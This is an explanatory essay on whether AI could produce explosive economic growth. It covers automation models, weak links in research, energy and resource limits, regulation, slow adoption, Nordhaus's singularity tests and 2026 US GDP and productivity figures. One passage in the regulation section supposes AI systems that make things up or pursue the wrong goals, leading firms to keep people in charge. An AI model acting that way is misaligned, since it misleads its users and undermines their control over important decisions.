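Jones and Tonetti use this approach to measure automation's contribution to American productivity since 1950. The moment at which a firm automates a task adds nothing to productivity in their model, because firms switch when a machine and a worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They write this as

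growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with every other source of productivity growth. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti calculate that the effective work done by each unit of labour grew by 2.3% a year, then subtract the part due to automation. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. When σ is 0.3, this contributed 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percentage points, a year. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so essentially all of the 1.2% annual growth in TFP must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

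A baseline near zero is plausible because the official statistics already count rising education separately. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate was in 1950.

They also imagine that firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for new tasks. Weak links would then have reduced capital's share of income to almost nothing by 2023, compared with the actual 42%, and 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would have been lost. The losses for single industries are smaller. Agriculture would have lost 28% of its TFP growth since 1950. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, the computer industry would have lost 20% and car manufacturing 57%.

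These percentages have varied. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a February summary of a talk by the two economists, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The January slides, which used a σ of 0.5, put the loss from freezing automation at 134% of TFP growth, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

The rate of automation is the weakest part of the evidence. Jones and Tonetti call it a "heroic measurement" because they got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which existed in 1950, and estimated how far firms had automated each one by each decade. Its estimates for American business average 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Nobody has checked these figures against an independent count, though Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times.

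If the true rate of automation were half as high, the baseline would rise from −0.1% to 1.1%, which is nearly all of TFP growth. Machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Because 0.1 is only a lower limit, automation could still have mattered a lot, but the method could no longer show that it did. The limit also relies on the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. That is plausible, because machines often excel at what people find hard, such as arithmetic, but nobody has tested it here either.

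### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then extend the model into the future. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research, so automation speeds up research as well as production. They try three assumptions about the last few tasks: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

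If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is just 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. The three assumptions about the last tasks make almost no difference for 75 years. After that, full automation leads to an explosion, while a permanent 3% of human tasks eventually brings growth down to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are supposed to get better at their work. (Jones and Tonetti chose that rate by introspection.)

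In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people have to keep some tasks. The May slides show faster growth in this case, and Bayesian Investor puts it at 13% by 2040. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so its dates would be too early even if it described AI well.

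A single number, Φ, decides whether growth in these simulations explodes. It measures increasing returns, like the c in the hyperbolic law, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Roughly,

Φ = (improvement of people + x/(1−σ)) / growth of output

where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. American business gives (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, and computers give about 2. The more exact value for American business is 0.95. With population growing at 1% a year, growth in income per person then heads towards 19% a year, though it takes centuries to get close. At 0.9 it would head towards only 9%.

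The history since 1950 therefore doesn't settle whether growth will eventually explode. In the January slides, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and growth did explode. The projections for the nearer future changed much less. Income in 2060 was 19% above the constant-growth path in the January projection and 13% above it in the March one. If automation continues at roughly its past rate, slow growth over the next few decades is a more robust result than any of the long-run ones.

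### Weak links in research

Weak links can also limit how much AI speeds up research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between tasks for people and tasks for machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the weak links hold back the rest.

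If machines get 1% better at the tasks they already do, the pace of research rises by s per cent, where s is now machines' share of research spending. With s at 20%, a 1% improvement speeds up research by only 0.2%. Machines' share of spending also falls as they improve, by the same logic as Baumol's cost disease, so each further improvement helps less. If machines became infinitely good at those tasks, the equations imply that research would speed up by a factor of

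(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, even unlimited productivity in the tasks machines already do would multiply output by at most 1.6 when machines account for 20% of spending, 4 when they account for half, and 100 when they account for 90%. So making AI much more intelligent has a limited effect unless it can also take on more of the work.

Designing a cancer drug shows how slow steps can limit the gains from speeding up others. Researchers may have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of the protein it affects, find a compound that blocks the protein, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made one of these steps far faster, but patients in a trial still take as long to respond. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that people should discuss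 the "marginal returns to intelligence" and ask what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones offers an answer that laboratories could measure in each field from what they spend on machines and people.

### How fast would automation have to be?

The 13% threshold that Davidson and colleagues calculated leaves weak links out. They also find that growth can explode despite weak links if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The equation for output per person shows what "fast enough" means. If machines are plentiful and people don't improve, growth is approximately

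x/(1−σ)

Growth is only steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. For growth to keep accelerating, that fraction has to keep rising. At σ = 0.3, income growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. Even in the computer industry, the rate was only about 4%.

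At that pace, the human share of tasks would fall from 19%, the ChatGPT estimate for 2023, to about 3% in ten years, and income would be about 14 times as high. If people then had to keep doing the last 3% of tasks forever, growth would soon fade. A permanent weak link of this size would therefore rule out a singularity but still allow roughly a decade of explosive growth, though reaching 3% that quickly would be hard.

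Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people seem likely to do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. It expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around the end of this decade, and thinks this forecast explains nearly all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti about growth. It also points out that the data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that learn many kinds of task at once.

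The point about the data is fair, because the forecasts depend on the past rate of automation. The case for a much faster rate is weaker. It relies partly on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and on the claim that progress will carry over to physical work. METR's tasks are done on a computer, so they don't help much in judging that claim. Robots that matched a typical worker would settle the argument in the blog's favour, but so far they have only been forecast.

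Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks that held everything else back, since those would be the most profitable to automate. But companies had the same incentive before 2023, so past rates of automation already include its effects. The incentive would change the forecast only if AI made those tasks easier to automate than before, or if the rewards for automating them became much larger.

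Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of labour that an economy can expand through investment. The model's machines can already do whole tasks without people, so digital workers would make a difference only if they could do tasks that today's machines can't. A bigger change would be to let people and AI work together on a task, as they often do, whereas the model assigns each task to one or the other. If better AI also makes a nurse or an electrician faster, then the weak links improve too, and 0.5% a year understates how fast people improve. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

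Some tasks may stay human because customers want a person to do them. Bayesian Investor accepts that this could be true of sport or dementia care but argues that neither is necessary for an industrial expansion. Robots could keep building factories without them. The effect on measured GDP is less clear. If manufactured goods were nearly free, people would spend more of their income on care and sport, so those sectors would count for more in total growth. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links to limit growth after 2030, but thinks that most will be things like energy and that human labour will no longer be the main constraint.

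## Can resources, regulation or slow adoption hold growth back?

Even if machines could do every task, an economy would still need energy, land and minerals. It would also have to construct buildings and test inventions, and governments, companies and customers would have to accept the machines. Some of these obstacles might prevent growth from ever reaching 30% a year. Others would only delay such fast growth, or end it once the economy was large enough.

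Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons growth might not become explosive even if AI can replace workers. They rate five as "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth (a 10–33% chance) and four as "very unlikely" (1–10%).

### Energy and heat

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, or about 19 terawatts (trillion watts) on average, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). At the top of the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,360 watts of sunlight, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. That comes to about 173,000 terawatts for the whole planet. The Earth reflects about 29% of this and absorbs the rest, roughly 6,400 times as much as people use.

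If output grows by 30% a year and each unit of output needs as much energy as it does now, energy use will equal the absorbed sunlight after

ln(6,400) / ln(1.30) ≈ 33 years

At 3% growth, it would take about 300 years.

Efficiency gains delay the limit on energy use much more for a slow-growing economy than for a fast-growing one. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* reports that the energy needed per unit of output has fallen by about 1% a year. If that continued, an economy growing by 3% a year would reach the limit in about 450 years, but one growing by 30% would delay it by only about a year. Efficiency might also improve faster in a faster-growing economy. Over the past 75 years, energy use rose sixfold while the world economy grew 14-fold, so each 1% of growth took about 0.7% more energy. If that ratio held at 30% growth, the limit would be about 49 years away.

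Heat could become a problem sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. By Murphy's formula, adding 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs warms it by about 0.6°C, and adding 10% warms it by about 6°C. If the economy grew 30% a year and energy use per unit of output stayed constant, human energy use would reach the 1% level after about 16 years and the 10% level after about 25. Solar panels on the ground, unlike nuclear reactors and fossil fuels, would avoid most of this warming, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

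Physical limits cap growth but don't prevent it from accelerating. Sixteen years of 30% growth would make the economy 67 times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these limits very unlikely to block explosive growth, and their calculation understates the room available. They find room for only a thousandfold increase in energy use because they take incoming sunlight to be about a quarter of NASA's figure and current energy use to be about double the Energy Institute's.

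In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Malani finds that waste heat either never constrains growth or does so in a few hundred years, depending on the assumptions. But this finding applies to ordinary growth, not to an economy growing by 30% a year. In the same analysis, historical improvements in productivity can support economic and population growth totalling only 1.2% a year.

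For the next few decades, how fast energy supply can grow matters more than its final limit. In 2025, total energy supply rose by 1.7% and electricity demand by 3%. Solar generation grew by 30%, but it still produced only 8.7% of the world's electricity. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the consultancy Kearney writes that grids and storage are growing more slowly than generation, which limits how useful the new power is. Binder estimates that an automated economy would need about four years to double its electricity generation, which implies growth of 19% a year. That is far above today's rate, but still too slow for 30% economic growth unless efficiency also improved quickly.

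### Land and minerals

Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in step with output, 30% annual growth would use up the rest, including every farm and forest, in 16 years. In practice, firms can build upwards or put better machines on the same site. Scarce land would still slow growth, but perhaps only to 26% a year, as in the earlier example with a 5% land share.

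A fixed stock of minerals can run out quickly if use grows fast. Ore that would last 100 years at today's rate of use would last 13 years if use grew by 30% a year, and ten times as much ore would last only 21. Recycling wouldn't help much at that growth rate, because scrap from machines built twenty years earlier would supply about 0.5% of the metal needed for new ones.

Murphy argues that an economy can't keep growing for long after its use of resources stops growing. If resources make up half of the economy and all further growth comes from elsewhere, their share falls to 5% once output has risen tenfold, which takes nine years at 30% annual growth. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free compared with incomes, and Murphy points out that one person could afford to buy them all and raise the price. The argument is strong for resources that people can't do without, but weaker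 for any single metal. Aluminium can replace copper in power lines, for example, and Malani finds that people have historically shifted away from resources in shorter supply.

In the debate published by Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu says a resource can hold back growth only if it is vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and its supply can't be raised tenfold even with a huge effort. His opponent, Matt Clancy, suggests rare earth metals as a possible case, but neither offers data on whether they meet these conditions. In Binder's calculation, costlier mining and energy added at most about a month to each doubling of output. This suggests that these costs wouldn't slow the first few doublings much, but they could still slow later ones, such as the tenth.

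Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the chance that an unforeseen input will run short. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since early farming, and they count one new bottleneck over that period, the limit on how fast the human population can grow. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another will appear before the growth rate rises tenfold. They then lower the estimate to "unlikely", because there seems to be enough land, energy and capital. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because there is only one past case.

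### Building and testing things

Factories and power stations take years to plan and build, so money that an economy saves today adds to its capital only later. Erdil and Besiroglu show how this affects growth in an automated economy. If it would grow at a rate g without delays, and investment takes D years on average to have its effect, it grows at

(√(1 + 4·D·g) − 1) / (2·D)

An economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by about 24% with a one-year delay, 19% with a three-year delay and 13% with a ten-year delay. Erdil and Besiroglu expect delays of a few years and think it safe to ignore them, because other parts of the calculation are more uncertain. But with a three-year delay, an economy reaches the threshold for explosive growth only if it would have grown by about 57% a year without the delay. Delays like this don't stop growth from accelerating, but they could easily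 keep it from becoming explosive.

Research can also be slow because experiments take time. Clancy points out that crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and rockets have to be built and launched. Besiroglu replies that a rich economy could test tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once, instead of one a year. AI could also design more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. Running tests in parallel costs more, because designs tested together can't use lessons from each other's failures, but the expense would be worthwhile if experiments were holding back growth.

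Covid-19 vaccines show how much vaccine development can be sped up. Vaccines usually take many years to develop, but companies went from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine in less than one, partly by overlapping stages of testing and starting production before they had the results. Even so, they had to wait months for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Testing a drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years would be much harder to speed up.

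Slow experiments would delay progress in medicine more than in software or manufacturing. Erdil and Besiroglu think unexpectedly difficult research is very unlikely to block explosive growth, because a fast-growing AI workforce could raise output even without new technology.

### Regulation and public refusal

Governments could slow AI by restricting large training runs, requiring human supervision in places such as hospitals and courts, or using copyright law to withhold training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for avoiding them would be enormous and AI keeps getting cheaper to train. Besiroglu estimates that training costs fall by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Enforcing a limit would then require unprecedented surveillance.

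Their main historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, workers and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when Parliament gave up and repealed the ban. The smuggling shows how hard it is to contain a valuable technology, but England wanted to use the machines itself, so technologies that countries have restricted at home are a better comparison.

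Nuclear power supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, about half its share in the mid-1990s. Safety rules and public opposition contributed to the decline, but so did high construction costs. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China kept building new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control because governments feared falling behind their rivals. Countries also lost fairly little by giving up reactors, since other power stations could produce the same electricity. A country that gave up AI while others grew by 30% a year would lose far more.

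Housing is a more troubling precedent for this argument. In cities such as London and San Francisco, planning rules have kept homes scarce for decades, even though new ones would sell for much more than they cost to build. The rules have survived despite these potential gains, partly because existing homeowners benefit from high prices and have a say in what their neighbours build. An automated economy would need permission for data centres, factories and power lines, and the people who could refuse it might gain little from agreeing.

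However, local refusals would have to be very widespread to prevent explosive growth of gross world product. Suppose countries that produce a fifth of the world's output grow by 40% a year, and the rest continue at 3%. World growth starts at about 10% and passes 30% after eight years, because the fast-growing countries soon make up most of the total. Refusal by most of the world would then only delay explosive growth, as long as the remaining countries could still get the resources they needed.

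Companies might also decide not to use AI that they couldn't control. If AI often made things up or pursued the wrong goals, firms would keep people in charge of important decisions. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, lists this among the strongest objections, along with regulation and the possibility that automation takes a century or more. If people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution were one third, full use of AI for the rest would raise output eightfold, which counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu still think problems controlling AI are unlikely to block explosive growth.

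### Slow adoption

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half of it by 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained why the change took so long. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners rearrange the whole factory. Computers also took a long time to have a clear effect. The first commercial microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

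The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster.

Besiroglu argues that AI could spread faster than earlier machines because it would require fewer changes to how people work. Earlier machines automated small parts of production, and companies had to reorganise the rest around them. An AI that could do whatever a person does could take over many tasks at once. This is plausible for office work, where a company could give an AI the same software and instructions as a new employee. A robot might fit into an existing factory in the same way, but somebody would have to build it first.

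Slow adoption can also delay most of the gains, because if tasks depend on one another, automating the last few is worth far more than automating the first few. Suppose machines take over 1% of the original tasks every year, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines are plentiful. Growth is then about 2% a year at the start, 4% when people still do half of the tasks, 20% when they do a tenth, and more than 30% when they do fewer than 7%. A century of gradual automation could therefore end in explosive growth, as long as machines eventually did nearly all of the tasks.

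Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would take that long. In the most extreme case they found plausible, full automation would need ten billion times as much computing as AI needs to affect the economy noticeably. They think better chips, better software and more spending would close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest, so they consider slow automation unlikely to block explosive growth. But their estimate covers how soon AI could do the work, and companies might take longer to start using it.

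Clancy points out that growth stayed close to 2% through earlier waves of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu think this record is very unlikely to be decisive, because electricity and computers could not replace workers in general.

### Services that people want from people

People already pay for human service when a machine would do. Samuel Hammond, in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, cites baristas in Washington, who earn about $17 an hour plus tips even though machines can pour coffee. People might also insist on human teachers, therapists, musicians or judges.

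The table shows how much output could rise if machines supplied unlimited amounts of everything except human services. It uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formulas, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between human services and other goods.

| Share that only people can provide | σ = 1/3, nobody changes jobs | σ = 1/3, all workers move | σ = 0.7, nobody changes jobs | σ = 0.7, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
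| 5% | 4.5 times | 89 times | 1,800 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 32 times | 320 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | 130 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it realistic that services provided by people make up 5–10% of consumption and that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between these services and other goods is 0.7. They also assume that displaced workers move into these services. They therefore expect output to rise at least a thousandfold and think a preference for human services is very unlikely to block explosive growth. But if these services are only 5% of consumption, moving everyone into them means twenty times as many workers providing them. Smaller classes and more personal care could absorb some of the extra work, but people don't have time for twenty times as many concerts and therapy sessions. If σ is one third and few workers move,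 output rises only 4.5-fold, which is explosive only if it takes less than six years.

Hammond adds that even rich people have only 24 hours a day to consume things. Jay Leno owns far more cars than he can drive, so Hammond regards them more as savings than as consumption. He also argues that if owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would exceed demand and profits would collapse. That might happen if the factories were meant to serve human shoppers, but owners could also want military power or settlements in space. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that AI systems might own property and buy things for themselves.

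### What would 30% growth measure?

Hammond thinks growth models mislead partly because they treat the economy as if it made one product. As a pizzeria grows, it may find ways to make pizza more cheaply, but customers eventually get tired of pizza and buy hamburgers. Ideas for making pizza don't necessarily help with hamburgers, so increasing returns in each business need not produce increasing returns in the whole economy. The objection is weaker for AI workers that could move easily between industries, but it is still a good reason to distrust calculations that use one value of r, the returns to research, for the entire economy.

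He also argues that gross domestic product (GDP) would lose its meaning if the economy changed enough. In a virtual world, someone could own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity. People might be much better off while production of real goods collapsed. Conversely, a billionaire's robots could transform Mars without improving anyone else's life.

Erdil and Besiroglu think bad measurement is unlikely to hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points to annual American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. That estimate is limited evidence about an economy in which most products are new or nearly free. But Erdil and Besiroglu also care about physical changes, and energy use, chip production and military strength could grow by 30% a year even if gross world product did not.

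Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. He thinks today's institutions couldn't cope with it, and that growth fast enough to overcome regulation would involve massive violations of property rights. He is partly predicting that institutions would stop such growth and partly warning about what would happen if they failed to.

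### Do the obstacles add up?

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", rather than any single obstacle, to hold back explosive growth, such as scarce materials in one industry, slow experiments in another and hard-to-get licences in a third. Industries without such problems might improve extremely fast, but their share of GDP would shrink, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If AI can do most or all human tasks, Clancy thinks there is a 10–20% chance that the economy will grow at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65%.

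Erdil and Besiroglu's ratings of nine objections to explosive growth show how the objections add up. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each range. Yet Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not once AI can do nearly everything, and call estimates below 20% unreasonably low.

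They explain the difference by arguing that the obstacles are related. If AI is extremely good at solving problems, it could find substitutes for scarce materials, design better experiments and make regulation more costly to maintain. If it is less capable, several obstacles could hold growth back at the same time. Clancy similarly objects that Besiroglu, in arguing that AI would overcome political resistance, already assumes that AI has become very powerful.

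By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered any probability between 25% and 75% reasonable. Clancy still doubted that economic models could predict anything so far outside past experience. He suspects that if intelligence can't make such predictions, AI may also have less power to transform the world than people expect. That doesn't quite follow, because AI could learn from experiments as well as from reasoning, although it would have to wait for the results.

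## Has growth begun to speed up?

If growth were accelerating, its rate would rise over many years, so a single fast quarter is weak evidence. Before growth itself changed, a larger share of income might go to the owners of machines, or companies might shift their investment towards computers. The economist William Nordhaus looked for several such signs in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus 2015, later published in the *American Economic Journal* as Nordhaus 2021). He concluded that a singularity, by which he means growth above 20% a year rather than infinite output, was not near.

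### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus considers two ways in which computing could speed up growth. The first works through demand and is Baumol's cost disease in reverse. If people spend a larger share of their income on the fastest-improving products as their prices fall, those products count for more in total growth. Suppose they improve by 10% a year and make up 5% of spending, while everything else improves by 1%. The economy then grows by about 1.5% a year. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, their share of spending reaches half after about 33 years, and growth reaches 5.5%. But growth can never exceed the fastest sector's 10%, so demand alone can't make it rise without limit.

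The second way works through supply. Companies produce with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, rapidly improving computers take over more and more of production. Output eventually depends on capital alone, and growth is

growth rate = h + s · (Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in computers, s is the savings rate and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Since Y/K itself grows at the rate h, growth keeps accelerating, though it never becomes infinite. In Nordhaus's simulation, computers improve by 10% a year, the workforce stays constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth takes about 70 years to become extreme, and passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%.

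He then checked for one sign of the demand-side version and six of the supply-side version. The data end around 2015, so the results below describe the economy before today's AI.

| Sign of acceleration | Present? | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the fastest-improving products | No | none |
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear | none |
| Productivity growth rises | No | none |
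| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | about 2100 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No | none |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes | over 100 years away |
| Productivity accelerates outside the computer industries | No | none |

On the demand side, shifts in spending had reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s. The last test checks whether official figures understated how fast computers were improving. If they did, the industries that use computers should have recorded unexplained productivity gains, but most did not.

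The second test is the most important for the theory. Nordhaus could not distinguish the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 1. The studies that Jones and Tonetti cite estimate it to be clearly below 1, which would change the test's result from "unclear" to "no".

The date of 2100 assumes that capital's share will keep rising at its past rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 80% around then, give or take 20 years. This is a weak way to date an acceleration, because anyone who expects one also expects such trends to steepen. The tests don't give a probability either. A commenter in *link post are we approaching the singularity* wasn't sure what chance Nordhaus would give to a singularity before 2100.

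In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share of output in American business outside farming fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That leaves 47% for everything else. If this remaining share kept rising by 0.47 points a year, it would take another 70 years to reach 80%, so the projected date has hardly changed. The fall in labour's share fits the theory, but it began long before companies could use AI to replace many workers, and Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors might explain part of it.

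### American growth in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, a pace that would give 4.3% over a full year. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) calls it the fastest growth in three years. The other main way of measuring the economy, which adds up incomes instead of production, gives nearly the same rate, 4.4%.

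But quarterly figures are volatile, and statisticians revise them repeatedly. The table uses the releases listed in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026). The latest figure for the end of 2025 comes from a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Third estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
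| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | due in December | 4.3% |

The latest figures imply growth of about 2.3% over the whole year. Growth for 2025 was 2.1%, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). Both figures include population growth, so income per person grew more slowly, close to its 150-year trend of 2% or a little below. There was a similar burst a year earlier. The Bureau's early 2026 releases put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.4%, but the economy then almost stopped growing for a quarter.

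The latest revision also shows how much growth figures depend on price estimates. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the upward revision to investment came mainly from software, because the government had revised its software prices. If prices rose by less than statisticians had thought, the same spending bought more software, so the estimate of real GDP rises even though actual output hasn't changed.

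Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better sign of whether AI is helping people produce more. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%. Because these figures came out before the GDP revision, the next estimate will probably be higher. Over the full year, though, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

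Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. If the faster rate lasted, output per hour would double in about 32 years instead of 47. But 2.2% is close to the average since the Second World War, and the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so productivity growth slowed while companies' use of AI was spreading. AI may have contributed to the improvement since 2019, but the timing gives little reason to think AI caused most of it.

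American growth also has a limited effect on gross world product. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, so raising its growth from 2.3% to 4.3% for a year would add about half a percentage point to world growth.

### How much of this growth comes from building for AI?

The clearest effect of AI on GDP so far is in investment. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, according to the first estimate. Within that, investment in information processing equipment grew by 37.4%, in software by 9.6% and in research and development by 7.5%.

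Business investment is roughly a seventh of American GDP, so its 12.7% growth contributed about 1.8 percentage points, around half of the 3.4% GDP growth in the first estimate. AI's share is uncertain, because companies also buy computers and software for other reasons. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that the growth in investment was almost entirely due to AI. If that is right, AI directly contributed roughly 1.8 points before subtracting imports.

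That subtraction could be large. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, spending $6 billion on imported chips and $4 billion on work and materials from the United States. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. The chips add nothing to GDP because another country produced them. They lower measured GDP only if statisticians count the import but miss the matching investment, for instance by recording it in a later quarter. Zahn, in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*, writes that chip imports probably pushed down the first estimate of GDP growth, which would require such a mismatch.

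The $4 billion of domestic work raises GDP as it takes place, even if nobody ever uses the data centre. It needn't raise productivity, because the builders and electricians may produce no more per hour than they did on their last project. Once the data centre is running, it can help other workers produce more per hour. But growth accounting first attributes that gain to the additional capital, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises only if output grows by more than the extra capital accounts for.

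Spending on data centres also adds to growth only if it keeps rising. If companies spend $10 billion this year and $10 billion next year, the second year's spending keeps GDP at its higher level but adds nothing to that year's growth. A fall in spending would reduce growth. GDP also does not subtract wear, so it counts a chip that lasts five years the same way as a bridge that lasts a century.

Some of the investment in AI probably replaces other investment. According to The National Memo, construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and companies in several parts of the country can't find enough construction workers. Spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years. When workers move from building offices to building data centres, GDP may hardly change. AI could also be raising consumption by pushing up share prices.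 The Standard reports that most of the increase in consumer spending comes from richer households whose shares have gained value. That effect could reverse if share prices fell, even without any change in the technology.

Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades. In the models of automation, machines keep getting cheaper as their number grows, but demand has risen faster than factories can expand. Readers of Binder's estimates worried about this kind of chip shortage. The shortage may be temporary, but it limits how much computing each dollar of investment buys.

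Rising prices could also raise computing's share of the economy. Falling prices kept it at about 3% to 4.5% of value added from 1985 to 2025, according to a chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Now that prices and quantities are both rising, computers' share of spending should increase. Their share of value added can rise too only if the owners of the new machines earn a good return on them. A sustained rise above 4.5% would be evidence that something had changed, but either more useful AI or higher chip prices could cause it.

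### Faster coding and more software

AI can make people much faster at a task without helping them produce much more that customers want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Weak links could explain the gap between coding and releases, because programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and fix what goes wrong. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but the other work takes as long as before. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken 36% of the time needed to produce one, and even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. This is only an illustration, because the speedup is based on the largest effect on coding, a 180% increase, and not all coding activity is useful.

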